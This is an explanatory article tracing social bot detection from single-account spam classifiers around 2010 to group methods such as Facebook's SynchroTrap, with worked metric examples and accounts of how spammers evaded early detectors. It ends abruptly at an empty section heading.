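# How social bot detection moved from single accounts to groups and adversarial methods

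## What social bots are and how detectors are built and scored

A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly, usually while posing as a person. Some bots push products or links, some repost political messages, and vendors sell others by the thousand as fake followers. Many only relay news. Social bot detection is the study of how to tell these accounts from the ones people run. The field took shape around 2010, mainly on Twitter (now X), and researchers have never agreed on exactly what counts as a social bot.

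### Bots, cyborgs and botnets

*The Rise of Social Bots*, by Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), gives a widely used definition of a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". This requires automation, interaction and imitation, but other writers drop or add conditions. Twitter's *Bot or not*, a company blog post from 2020, requires only automation. *Social Bots*, by Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), includes any fully or partly automatic agent that communicates online for a purpose, which covers customer-service chat programs and even Apple's Siri. Some definitions instead require hostile intent. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017), a survey by Stefan Stieglitz and colleagues, cites one under which the account must belong to an adversary or be hijacked, which excludes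 helpful bots.

In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), Stefano Cresci, a computer scientist at Italy's National Research Council, attributes the disagreement over definitions partly to differences between fields. He writes that computer scientists look at technical properties such as activity levels and the degree of automation, while social scientists define bots by their social or political consequences. The two approaches pick out different accounts. For example, the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg reportedly employed hundreds of people to post under invented names. Journalists often called these accounts "Russian bots", and their use and effect resembled those of a bot campaign, but people wrote the posts. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest the term "sockpuppet" for such hand-run false identities.

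Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024. All of them include automation, but only some include imitation, content or relationships. Ng and Carley's own definition leaves out purpose because the same software can serve good or bad ends.

Some accounts are only partly automated. In *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (2010), Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues described the cyborg, an account that is either a bot-assisted human or a human-assisted bot. A typical case is a company account where a program posts headlines all day and an employee occasionally answers customers. There is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes a cyborg, and Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether a person who schedules posts in advance already counts. Estimates of how many accounts are automated depend heavily on how cyborgs are classified. When Chu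 and colleagues ran their classifier over about 512,000 Twitter accounts, it labelled 48.7% human, 37.5% cyborg and 13.8% bot, so counting cyborgs as automated raises the automated share from about a seventh to just over half.

In social bot research, a botnet is a set of social media accounts that one operator controls for a shared purpose. The accounts need not follow one another or be visibly linked. The older meaning, from computer security, is a network of computers that malware has taken over. The two senses still overlap. Latah (2019), in *The Art of Social Bots*, uses "social botnet" for a botnet that receives its commands through a social network. Security researchers also use "sybils" for false identities that a single actor runs at the same time.

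### What an outsider can see

For most of this history, Twitter let outside programs request data through a public interface, or API. A researcher could collect an account's profile, its posts and their exact times, the application that sent each post, the accounts it followed and its followers. Researchers use these data to compute features, which are measured properties that a program can compare. Ferrara and colleagues sort features into six classes: network, user, friends, timing, content and sentiment. A simple feature can be very informative. In Chu and colleagues' data, 97% of the average bot's posts contained an outside link, compared with 29% of the average human's.

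Gorwa and Guilbeault list IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints (the combination of settings that identifies a particular browser) among the data that platforms have and academics lack. If one machine logs in to two hundred accounts, the company may be able to see that directly, though a careful operator can disguise the address. Outsiders have to infer from the accounts' behavior that they are under common control. Twitter emphasized this gap in its 2020 post, calling tools that rely on public account information "extremely limited" and saying that it used hundreds of signals itself. The post gives no error rates for Twitter's own methods, so readers can't judge from it how much those signals help.

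Outside researchers also see only some of the accounts and posts on a platform. Facebook's public interface was so restricted that, as of 2018, nearly all studies of bot activity used Twitter. Grimme and colleagues report that Twitter's live stream delivered only between 1% and 40% of the traffic, depending on the topic. Some accounts also disappear before researchers can score them. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) tried to score 96,836 accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation, using Botometer, a public tool that rates how bot-like a Twitter account is. Only 66.9% received a score. Twitter had suspended 14.2%, another 13.3% no longer existed, and most of the rest were private. Suspended accounts probably include more bots than average, so the accounts without scores are unlikely to be a random sample.

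### One account or many, labels or none

A bot detector can either evaluate each account from that account's own data or compare many accounts to find suspicious similarities. It can also use supervised or unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, people label example accounts as bot or human, and an algorithm finds the combination of features that best reproduces those labels. It then applies the same rule to new accounts. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and looks for clusters or anomalies in the data. All four combinations of these choices exist, but writers often confuse the two choices because early detectors mostly evaluated single accounts using labels, while many group detectors use none.

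Botometer evaluates accounts one at a time. It computes more than 1,200 features for each account and compares them with what it learned from labelled examples.

A detector that Xin Ruan and colleagues published in 2015 also judges single accounts, but without using bot or human labels. As Cresci describes it, the system builds a profile of each account's habits and flags the account when its behaviour departs sharply from that profile. It is designed to catch hijacked accounts, which were genuine until someone else took them over.

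Digital DNA, a method from Cresci and colleagues, analyzes groups of accounts and doesn't need labeled examples. It encodes each account's actions as a string of characters and looks for long substrings that many accounts share. People rarely do the same things in the same order for long, so a long substring shared by many accounts suggests that one program controls them.

Detectors that analyze groups and learn from labeled accounts are harder to find. The nearest example is SybilRank (2012), though it needs only a few labels and is better described as semi-supervised. It examines the whole network of connections, assuming that fake accounts have few links to real users and many to each other. It starts from accounts known to be genuine and treats links to them as evidence of legitimacy. However, fake accounts may have more links to real users than it assumes. Ferrara and colleagues cite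 an infiltration experiment on Facebook in which over 20% of users accepted friend requests indiscriminately and over 60% accepted them from anyone with whom they shared a contact.

A single-account detector can judge one suspicious profile, but it will miss a bot that closely resembles a person. A group detector can catch that bot because it resembles other bots in the same botnet, but it needs enough of them to compare. Cresci warns that group detectors may miss small, loosely coordinated botnets and flag real people who coordinate tightly.

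### Where the labels come from

Even an unsupervised detector needs labelled accounts for testing. Researchers seldom know for certain who runs an account, so someone reads it and assigns a label. Chu and colleagues usually checked 60 or more posts per account and opened the links. They counted original, specific remarks as evidence of a human, and repeated posts, spam links, heavy automation and mass following as evidence of a bot. They labelled 1,000 humans, 1,000 cyborgs and 1,000 bots for training and the same numbers again for testing. TwiBot-20, a later collection, used crowdsourced annotators. It kept only accounts on which at least four of five agreed, according to *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*.

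Both procedures exclude difficult cases. Chu and colleagues discarded accounts they could not classify with confidence, and TwiBot-20 dropped accounts on which its annotators disagreed. Detectors therefore probably score higher on the remaining accounts than they would on the full set. The scoring is also somewhat circular, because if annotators treat spam links as a sign of a bot, a program that counts spam links can easily match their labels, whether or not the accounts are actually bots.

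### Precision, recall, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Suppose the task is to find bots. True positives (TP) are bots that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are bots it misses. False positives (FP) are other accounts it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are other accounts it correctly leaves alone. The usual measures combine these four counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of flagged accounts that are bots.
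- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of bots that the detector flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is the harmonic mean of the two, and it stays close to the lower one.
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]. It runs from −1, where every label is wrong, through 0, which is no better than chance, to 1, where every label is right.

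The test results of Chu and colleagues make a convenient example:

| Actual class | Labelled human | Labelled cyborg | Labelled bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 949 | 51 | 0 |
| Cyborg | 98 | 828 | 74 |
| Bot | 0 | 63 | 937 |

All of the classifier's errors involved cyborgs, either as the true class or as the predicted class, so it never labeled a human as a bot or a bot as a human.

If only the pure bots count as bots, TP = 937, FN = 63, FP = 74 and TN = 1,926. Precision is 937/1,011, or 0.927. Recall is 937/1,000, or 0.937, and F1 is 0.932. The MCC is (937 × 1,926 − 74 × 63) / √(1,011 × 1,000 × 2,000 × 1,989), or 0.898.

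Chu and colleagues mention a strict policy that counts cyborgs as bots too. Under this policy, TP becomes 1,902, FN 98, FP 51 and TN 949. Precision rises to 0.974, recall to 0.951 and F1 to 0.962, while the MCC falls to 0.890. The classifier and the accounts are the same, and the number of errors rises from 137 to 149. F1 still improves because the 828 correctly labelled cyborgs were previously true negatives, which do not affect F1, and are now true positives. A program that flagged all 3,000 accounts would have an F1 of 0.80 under the strict policy. Its MCC would be 0 by convention (the formula gives zero divided by zero), which is a fairer score because the program does not distinguish bots from humans at all.

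Precision also depends on how common bots are where the detector is used. One-third of the test set is bots, but Chu and colleagues estimated that their wider sample was 13.8% bots and 37.5% cyborgs. In 1,000 accounts with that mix, the classifier would flag about 129 of the 138 bots and wrongly flag about 28 of the 375 cyborgs, so its precision would drop from 0.927 to about 0.82.

Many detectors give each account a score, and the researcher has to choose the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. On Botometer's scale of 1 to 5, earlier studies used thresholds from 2.5 to 4. Lowering the threshold catches more bots but also wrongly flags more people. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* handled this by repeating its calculations at every tenth of a point in that range. Critics consider the whole practice unsound, and *Investigating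 the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that studies of this kind have mostly counted wrongly flagged humans. Ferrara and colleagues regard false positives as the worst kind of error for a platform that suspends accounts, since the company would rather miss a bot than lock out a real user.

None of these measures shows whether a detector will work on accounts unlike those it was tested on. MIT Sloan describes research in which models did well on the dataset they were trained on but sometimes did little better than random guessing on another. On many of the datasets, simply checking whether an account had ever "liked" a post was almost as accurate as using a complex model. A high F1 on a single dataset may mostly reflect quirks in how the data was collected.

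### A history in three periods

Cresci divides the history of the field into three periods. In the first, researchers mostly trained supervised classifiers on single accounts. Cresci counts *Detecting spam in a Twitter network*, by Yardi, Romero and colleagues (January 2010), as the earliest study. It examined spam around a one-time Twitter meme and found that spam accounts and legitimate users differed in their network structure. Bot makers responded to detection with more convincing accounts, and from 2012–13 several teams turned to groups, reasoning that bots under common control would still be detectable because they act alike. The third period began in 2018–19 with adversarial methods, in which researchers build or simulate evasive bots to find a detector's weaknesses before real operators do. Cresci supports this outline by classifying more than 230 published detectors.

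Moving from single accounts to groups changes what a detector judges, while adversarial testing changes how researchers train or challenge it. Researchers can use adversarial testing as easily on a single-account detector as on a group one. Publication dates can show when detection methods changed, but showing that evolving bots forced the change requires evidence that older detectors failed on newer bots and that newer methods caught what the older ones missed.

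## The first classifiers of single accounts and the spammers who evaded them, 2010 to 2013

Most of the early detectors looked for spam. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) describes how people long ran much of a spam campaign by hand, so a bigger campaign cost more. Bots removed much of that cost in the late 2000s, and by 2010 several teams were training classifiers to find the accounts behind the spam. Each team first needed a few hundred confirmed spammers as examples. Finding them by reading random profiles was slow, and reports from other users were unreliable because anyone could report an innocent account.

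### Decoy accounts

The teams got their examples from decoys. Security researchers already used honeypots, which are computers left open to attack so that defenders can study the attackers. In *Social Honeypots* (2008), Webb and Caverlee's group applied this idea to social networks by putting 51 invented profiles on MySpace, one for each US state and one for Washington, D.C. In four months, 1,570 profiles sent the decoys unsolicited friend requests. Strangers have little reason to approach a profile that never contacts anyone, so the ones who do are suspects.

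Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna, in *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks* (2010), ran the largest of these early experiments. They created 900 decoy accounts, 300 each on Facebook, MySpace and Twitter. For the Facebook and MySpace decoys, they collected names and ages from real profiles and recombined them so that the decoys would look typical of each site. The decoys sent no friend requests and accepted every one they received. For about a year, scripts visited the decoys and recorded what arrived. The scripts visited about one account every two minutes, because faster visits might have led the sites to delete the decoys as bots.

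Of the 397 Twitter accounts that followed a decoy, 361 were spammers, compared with 173 of the 3,831 Facebook accounts that sent one a friend request, or less than 5%. The other Facebook requests came from real people, some of whom collected friends to look popular and some of whom knew a real person with the decoy's name. The decoys shortened the search for spammers, but because real people also contacted them, the researchers still had to check and label each profile by hand.

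### From decoys to a working detector

While checking the profiles, Stringhini and colleagues noted what the spammers had in common and turned it into six features:

- the number of accounts followed divided by the number of followers, since few people return a stranger's request
- the share of messages that contain a link
- the similarity of the account's messages, based on how many words each pair has in common
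- the repetition of first names among its friends, because some Facebook bots seemed to work through lists of names
- the number of messages sent, which was under 20 for most of the spam bots
- the number of friends

The features needed adjusting for Twitter. Many legitimate users follow thousands of news accounts and have only a few hundred followers, so the first ratio made them look like spammers. The researchers therefore divided the ratio by the number of followers a second time. For a bot that follows 1,000 accounts and has 10 followers, this lowers the ratio from 100 to 10. For a person who follows 3,000 accounts and has 300 followers, it lowers the ratio from 10 to about 0.03. The bot's ratio goes from 10 times the person's to 300 times. The researchers also dropped the repeated first names feature for Twitter because it did not separate spammers from other users.

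They then trained a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the examples and combines their answers. The Twitter version learned from 500 spammers and 500 legitimate accounts. They estimated its errors with tenfold cross-validation, splitting the examples into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.5% of the legitimate accounts and missed 3% of the spammers. The true error rates are probably higher, because some of the 500 spammers came from Twitter's public timeline, where the researchers had picked them for standing out on features the classifier also used: the following ratio, the share of links or the similarity of their messages.

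The team ran a better test between March and June 2010, applying the classifier to live Twitter accounts and sending the results to the company. The classifier examined 135,834 profiles and flagged 15,932. Twitter reported 75 of these as mistakes and deleted the other 15,857, which puts precision at 99.5%. Few later studies had the platform check their results.

Recall was much weaker, and well short of the 97% from cross-validation. The researchers read a sample of 100 profiles that the classifier had labeled legitimate and found six spammers. If those 100 were typical of the crawl, the classifier missed about 7,200 spammers and caught roughly 69% of the total. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

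The crawl also can't be used to estimate how common spam was, because the team found profiles by searching for words that known spammers used. About 12% of those profiles were spam, but in a random sample of 40,000 profiles, the classifier flagged only 102, or about 0.3%.

Lee, Caverlee and Webb, in *Uncovering Social Spammers* (2010), built a similar system that kept updating its training set. Decoys collected suspects, and a classifier trained on them searched the wider network for more. People checked the accounts it flagged, and the checked accounts were added to the training set. The updates were meant to keep up with spammers, who changed their habits so quickly that a fixed set of examples became outdated.

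Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on 627 spam profiles and 388 legitimate ones from MySpace. The best classifier labelled 99.2% of them correctly in cross-validation. The most informative feature was the wording of the "About Me" section. They expected it to remain useful because a spammer can freely change an age or marital status but still has to include a sales pitch. Accuracy fell to 89% on Twitter, where they classified 104 legitimate users, 61 spammers and 107 "promoters", who mixed advertising with ordinary tweets.

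Both classifiers did worse on accounts from outside the training data. On a large MySpace crawl, precision was only about 70%, even after the team filtered out a common false alarm caused by links to page decorations. Lee and colleagues attributed this to timing, because the decoys had collected spam in 2007 while the crawl contained profiles from 2006. If they were right, the look of MySpace spam changed substantially in about a year. Detection may not have caused that change, since spammers also switch products and sales pitches for commercial reasons. On Twitter, where the decoy data predated the crawl, precision started at 75% and reached 82% after two rounds of feedback. Each round flagged only about 20 accounts, so the improvement amounts to one or two accounts.

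### Looking for automation instead of spam

Chu and colleagues wanted to know whether a program was running an account, whatever it posted, so their classifier of humans, cyborgs and bots used evidence of how an account behaved as well as what it said. Its most original part measured how regular the gaps between tweets were, because a simple program, unlike a person, posts at regular intervals. The measure was conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next gap once the previous ones are known. An account that tweets every thirty minutes has a conditional entropy near zero.

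Short records distort this measure. In a few hundred tweets, almost every long sequence of gaps occurs only once, so the next gap looks perfectly predictable simply because there is nothing to compare it with. Chu and colleagues added a correction:

CCE(m) = CE(m) + perc(m) × EN(1)

Here CE(m) is the conditional entropy of a gap given the m − 1 gaps before it, perc(m) is the share of sequences of length m that are unique, and EN(1) is the entropy of single gaps. As sequences get longer and more of them are unique, the second term grows and offsets the false drop in the first. The account's score is the lowest value over all lengths. The method needs more than 100 tweets, so it doesn't work on new or quiet accounts.

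Another feature was the application used to send each tweet, which Twitter then named in a label beside the tweet. In the training data, people sent about half their tweets from Twitter's website, while bots sent 42% of theirs through programs not registered with Twitter. Other features were the output of a text filter like those used against email spam and the share of tweets containing links.

Chu and colleagues combined the features using linear discriminant analysis, which gives each account a human score, a cyborg score and a bot score. Each score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, and the highest score decides the label. Timing entropy had a weight of 14.3 in the human score, 9.7 in the cyborg score and 4.4 in the bot score, so irregular timing pushed an account towards "human". A higher share of links pushed it towards "bot", with weights of −3.4, 3.3 and 8.5 in the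 same order.

Earlier work had found that bots follow many accounts and attract few followers. This difference had seemed a promising way to detect bots but turned out to be nearly useless. Chu and colleagues found bots that unfollowed anyone who did not follow back, which kept the two numbers close. These bots may have been adapting to Twitter's limit on how far the number of accounts a user followed could exceed their number of followers, and not to any researcher's classifier. Chu and colleagues also saw spam bots posting proverbs between their advertisements.

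### What the 2010 classifiers assumed

All of these systems measured accounts one at a time, so they had to assume that each bot differs visibly from a person. Lee and colleagues stated a version of this assumption as their hypothesis, which was that spammers' behavior correlates with observable features that distinguish them from legitimate users.

The two spam studies also tended to treat spammers as bots. Stringhini and colleagues said they assumed most spam accounts were automated and used "spam profiles" and "bots" as synonyms. Lee and colleagues looked for signs of automation and found that about 20% of the Twitter accounts their classifier flagged were bots posting through the API. Some of the others may have been automated in ways that were harder to detect, but the share is low enough to cast doubt on treating spammers as bots.

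Some spammers already seemed to blend in. Stringhini and colleagues classed 416 of the bots that contacted their decoys as "greedy", meaning that every message carried spam, and 98 as "stealthy", meaning that most messages looked innocent. Stealthier bots seemed to last longer. In one large campaign, bots sent an average of 1.88 messages a day and lasted eight days before Twitter or Facebook removed them. In another, they sent one message every twenty days or so, most of them harmless, and lasted 198 days. With only eight campaigns to compare, other differences could explain part of the gap, but spammers who noticed it would have had good reason to send messages less often.

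### Testing the assumption

In *Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011), Yang, Harkreader and Gu measured how well published detectors caught spammers who were trying to evade them. They extended the work in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (2013), and the figures below come from that version unless the text cites 2011.

The researchers collected 485,721 Twitter accounts and more than 14 million tweets. In each round, their program took 20 accounts from the public timeline and gathered all their followers and all the accounts they followed. To find spammers, the researchers checked links against Google Safe Browsing, a blacklist of dangerous sites. They also opened each link in a real browser on an isolated virtual machine and watched for unauthorized changes to its files or settings. If more than 10% of an account's collected tweets contained a malicious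 link, they reviewed the account manually. They confirmed 2,060 of the 2,933 candidates as spammers.

Next they rebuilt four detectors from 2010, by Lee and colleagues, Stringhini and colleagues, A. Wang, and Fabrício Benevenuto and colleagues. For each, they computed the published features on the new accounts and retrained the classifier. The test set held the 2,060 spammers and 20,000 accounts with no malicious links. The best detector, that of Benevenuto and colleagues, caught 78% of the spammers, and the worst, Wang's, caught 61%. In the 2011 version, which used three rebuilt detectors and only 500 spammers, the catch rates ranged from 51% to 73%.

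When Yang and colleagues examined the spammers that the detectors had missed, they found two kinds of evasion. Some spammers had improved their profile statistics by acquiring followers or posting more often. Others had disguised their content by mixing spam with ordinary tweets or by rewording the same message so that no two copies matched. Spammers could openly buy followers for about half a cent to five cents each and use free software to do the rewording.

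The individual examples leave little doubt that spammers were evading the detectors, but it is less clear how much of the detectors' failure this explains. The main statistical evidence is that the missed spammers had follower and tweet counts closer to those of ordinary accounts than spammers in general did. But a classifier that relies on those counts will always miss spammers who look ordinary, whether or not they faked the numbers. The accounts also come from a single collection, so they can't show whether spammers changed over time.

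The make-up of the test set matters too. Stringhini and colleagues had trained on equal numbers of spammers and legitimate accounts, while Yang and colleagues used about ten legitimate accounts for every spammer, which makes a classifier less likely to flag any account. With equal numbers, Yang and colleagues' own detector caught 94.7% of spammers and wrongly flagged 5.3% of legitimate accounts. At ten to one, it caught 85.3% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. The change in the mix alone therefore lowered recall by more than nine points, and it probably also explains some of the apparent decline of the 2010 detectors.

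### Ten features that are harder to fake

Yang and colleagues reasoned that spammers control their own accounts but not the accounts around them, and still need automation to reach many victims. From this, the researchers derived ten new features in four groups.

Three features describe the account's place in the network of who follows whom. The local clustering coefficient measures how many of an account's neighbours are connected to one another:

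LC(v) = 2e / (K(K − 1))

K is the number of neighbours and e is the number of links among them. Ten neighbours form 45 possible pairs, so nine links give a coefficient of 0.2. People tend to follow friends and colleagues who know each other, while a spammer follows strangers, so the spammer's coefficient should be lower.

Betweenness centrality measures how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others:

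BC(v) = [1 / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] × Σ δst(v) / δst

The sum runs over all pairs of other accounts s and t, δst is the number of shortest paths from s to t, δst(v) is the number that pass through v, and n is the number of accounts in the network. A spammer that follows people who have no connection to one another creates shortcuts between them and raises its own score. The last network feature is the share of followed accounts that follow back. This share was below 0.2 for about 70% of the spammers but also for about half of all accounts, so it is weak evidence on its own.

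The neighbour features describe the accounts that an account follows. Two are averages: the mean number of followers those accounts have and the mean number of tweets. The third divides the number of accounts followed by their median number of followers. An account that follows 1,000 others with a median of 100 followers scores 10, while a person who follows 100 such accounts scores 1. The feature uses the median because following a handful of celebrities would greatly raise the average but barely change the median.

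The automation features use the same application label that Chu and colleagues used. They measure the share of tweets sent through unregistered programs, the share of those tweets that contain links, and how similar those tweets are to one another. A spammer who adds handwritten tweets to dilute the spam changes the overall figures but leaves the automated tweets as repetitive as before. A timing feature roughly measures how fast an account follows others by dividing the number of accounts it follows by its age.

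The new detector combined these ten features with eight older ones. Its best detection rate was 85.4%, and with every algorithm tried it caught more spammers than any of the four rebuilt detectors. To check that the new features were responsible, Yang and colleagues ran it with and without them:

| Algorithm | Spammers caught, old features only | Spammers caught, new features added | Legitimate accounts flagged, old features only | Legitimate accounts flagged, new features added |
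|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 73.7% | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Decision tree | 69.7% | 84.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Bayesian network | 76.2% | 83.8% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Decorate | 69.7% | 85.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Decorate combines a deliberately varied set of classifiers. The improvement is the most convincing result in the study because it holds across all four algorithms and does not come from flagging more innocent accounts.

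### What counted as a spammer

The result covers only accounts that spread malware or phishing links, not all Twitter spammers or bots. Yang and colleagues chose these accounts because they did the most harm. An account that constantly advertised diet pills through safe links counted as legitimate. Lee and colleagues had designed their Twitter classifier to catch promoters as well, so some accounts it was meant to find could be labeled legitimate in this test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 2,060 spammers may have been hijacked accounts of real people, and the study did not establish which accounts were automated.

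They identified 0.4% of their accounts as spammers, which they described as a lower bound. For comparison, Thomas, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, identified over 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended for disruptive activity in seven months.

The narrow definition caused problems when Yang and colleagues tested their detector on 3,500 new, unlabelled accounts, as they reported in 2011. It flagged 70, which the team read and judged to be 37 spammers, 25 promotional advertisers and 8 innocent accounts. They counted the advertisers as correct and reported a precision of 88.6% (62 of 70). But the training data had treated advertisers as legitimate unless they posted malicious links. If the advertisers count as errors, precision falls to 53% (37 of 70). Even among the 37 spammers, only 17 had posted links that Google's blacklist flagged as malicious. The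 detector had evidently learned a broader kind of spammy behaviour than its labels described, which may be useful in practice but makes its accuracy hard to state.

### Ranking features by the cost of faking them

A spammer who learns about the new features can try to fake those as well. Yang and colleagues therefore asked what it would cost, and defined the robustness of a feature F as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

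C(F) is the money, time or effort the spammer spends to evade the feature, and P(F) is the profit from the spam that then gets through. If C(F) is much larger than P(F), evasion isn't worthwhile and the feature is robust.

For the ratio of accounts followed to followers, the formula becomes

R = (N / T) × c − N × p

where N is the number of accounts the spammer wants to follow, T is the highest ratio that still looks normal, c is the price of a follower and p is the profit from each account followed. With N = 2,000 and T = 1, the spammer needs 2,000 followers. Yang and colleagues put the bill at about $50, which is little compared with what 2,000 potential victims might bring in. The share of tweets with links is similarly cheap to fake. If the limit is one tweet in ten, the spammer has to post nine harmless tweets for each malicious one, and software can do that at almost no cost.

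Reciprocal links are harder to obtain. On average, 22.1% of the accounts that a Twitter user followed returned the follow. To match that average, a spammer following 2,000 strangers would need about 440 of them to follow back, and has no way to make them. Raising the median in the neighbour feature is harder still, because about half of the accounts the spammer follows would have to be popular, leaving fewer follows for potential victims.

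On this basis, Yang and colleagues graded 24 features from their own and earlier work, rating 16 low, 4 medium and 4 high. The four high ones are account age, betweenness centrality, the clustering coefficient and the neighbour feature based on the median. Account age rates high because nobody can backdate an account, and buying an established one was expensive (they cite a bid of $1,550). Other counts differ, however. The detailed list in the 2013 paper has 25 features, with 15 low, 6 medium and 4 high, and one 2011 version gives 14, 6 and 4. The 2011 count would match the first one if two ratios based on follower counts moved from medium to low, where they seem to belong given the argument about $50.

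The formula mostly serves to organize the argument. Yang and colleagues had no data on spammers' profits, so they could not calculate R for any feature, and they left profit out altogether for reciprocal links. They presented the model as a first attempt. It also assesses one feature at a time, although a spammer has to evade a classifier that combines 18 features.

A feature that is hard to fake may also be of little use for finding spammers. When Yang and colleagues ranked their 18 features by how well each separated spammers from other accounts, the median-based neighbour feature came 16th or 17th on all three statistics they tried. Betweenness centrality came third on one and last or next to last on the others. The most informative feature overall was the share of tweets sent through unregistered programs, which they graded as moderately hard to fake. They argued that the weaker features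 still help with the most evasive spammers. They may be right, but they added all ten new features at once, so the experiment can't show which ones helped. The network features also took a lot of computation, and the team had to estimate them from partial data.

### Reasoning about an opponent, one account at a time

Yang and colleagues considered how adversaries would respond well before the period that Cresci names for such thinking, and so did others. Lee and colleagues had called spam detection an "adversarial classification problem" in 2010, and Chu and colleagues had discussed which of their features a bot could imitate. Yang and colleagues went further by taking spammers' budgets into account in their design. They still predicted spammers' responses only on paper, whereas later researchers simulated evasive bots and ran detectors against them. Yang and colleagues' estimates of what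 spammers would find too expensive therefore went untested at the time, and their classifier did poorly on newer bots in a 2017 test.

The classifier also still judged one account at a time. Even the network features describe a single account's surroundings, and the classifier never compares the behavior of two suspects. Yang and colleagues came close to that idea when they considered spammers who follow one another to improve their network scores. They noted that this would make the spammers vulnerable to methods that look for clusters of fake accounts, but they left those methods to others.

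Stringhini and colleagues had already compared accounts with one another. They grouped the spammers they had found by the web page each one advertised and discovered a single campaign of 5,530 bots on Twitter and Facebook, all promoting the same adult site. They used this grouping only after identifying the individual spammers, not to decide which accounts to flag.

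## SynchroTrap and the search for synchronised accounts at Facebook, 2012 to 2014

Facebook's engineers searched for accounts that kept acting together and treated that as evidence against them, whereas Stringhini's team had identified spammers first and then grouped them. Facebook's best-documented system of this kind is SynchroTrap, which ran on Facebook and Instagram from 2013.

### Why one operator's accounts act together

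Suppose a customer pays for 10,000 likes on a Facebook page within a week. An account can like a page only once, so the seller needs 10,000 accounts to like it before the deadline. Creating or hijacking each account takes time or money, so the seller reuses the accounts for later customers. After a few orders, thousands of accounts have liked the same unrelated pages in the same weeks.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) introduced SynchroTrap in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. They call an operator's target and deadline "mission constraints", and the limits on the operator's computers "resource constraints". They speculate that operators tend to run many accounts from a few machines in short stretches, because rented computers cost money by the hour and infected ones can go offline at any time. Their examples fit this explanation. In one, 450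 accounts spent a week uploading photos that advertised diet pills, switching between a handful of IP addresses. The uploads of 450 randomly chosen users, by contrast, were scattered across times and addresses.

Sellers of fake likes seem to use each account for many orders. In *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* (2014), Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues bought likes from several sellers and found that the accounts delivering them had liked nearly ten times as many pages as ordinary users. A seller could make each account behave normally, but would then need far more accounts to fill the same orders. Followers are cheap to buy, but synchrony is harder to get rid of because it comes from the work the accounts are used for.

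### Pages liked in lockstep

Facebook first applied this idea to page likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defined suspicious behaviour as at least n users liking the same m or more pages, with the likes for each page falling inside one short time window. Each page has its own window, so a group that likes one page in January and another in July can still fit the definition. In practice, the program also accepts users who match on most of the pages.

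This rule limits how fast a group can act. Beutel and colleagues illustrate it with 20 users, 5 pages and one week, because Facebook keeps its real settings secret. With these settings, an operator with 1,000 accounts could have all of them like four pages. On every page after that, a twentieth like within a week would make those 20 accounts a suspicious group, so the operator could add fewer than three likes a day. Facebook could hardly impose such a strict limit on individual users.

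To check the results, Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 randomly selected clusters from February 2013 and found that all of them involved deceit. Only five involved fake accounts. In 13 others, malicious browser extensions were liking pages from real people's accounts, and the remaining four came from other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Lockstep behaviour was good evidence of manipulation, but it usually didn't mean that the accounts were fake.

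CopyCatch relies on the fact that a user can like a page only once. But people log in and upload photos repeatedly, and Cao and colleagues point out that the amount of computation CopyCatch's search needs grows exponentially with the number of repeats.

### How SynchroTrap compares two accounts

SynchroTrap handles repeated actions by comparing accounts two at a time. It examines each function of the site separately, since a campaign that uploads spam photos may do nothing unusual elsewhere. Within a function, it represents each action as ⟨U, T, C⟩, where U is the user, T is the time and C is the "constraint object", something an attacker's accounts are likely to share. C is the page for page likes and the IP address for logins and photo uploads.

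Actions by two different users i and j match if

Ci = Cj and |Ti − Tj| ≤ Tsim

For two actions to match in SynchroTrap, they must involve the same object and occur within a set time of each other, such as one hour. With a one-hour limit, two accounts match if they like the same page at 14:05 and 14:50, but not if the second like comes at 16:00.

The program then calculates how much of the two accounts' activity matches over a longer period, such as a week. It uses the Jaccard similarity:

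Sim(Ui, Uj) = |Ai ∩ Aj| / |Ai ∪ Aj|

Ai and Aj are the two accounts' sets of actions. The numerator is the number of matches, and the denominator is the total number of actions, counting each matched pair once. If one account performs 10 actions, the other performs 8, and 6 pairs match, the denominator is 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 and the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. Two accounts whose actions all matched would score 1.

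An operator can try to lower the similarity score by padding accounts with unrelated actions. If the two accounts in the example each add ten, their similarity falls to 6/32, or about 0.19. SynchroTrap makes this harder by scoring each function separately, so extra photo uploads don't affect the score for page likes. It can also calculate similarity for a single object, so that logins from other addresses don't dilute the logins from a shared one. This doesn't help with page likes or app installations, because a user acts on each object only once and the score for one object can only be 0 or 1. For those, SynchroTrap adds up the actions on all objects, so padding still works. Hooi, Shin and colleagues later built a group detector to withstand such disguise, described in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*.

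### From pairs to clusters

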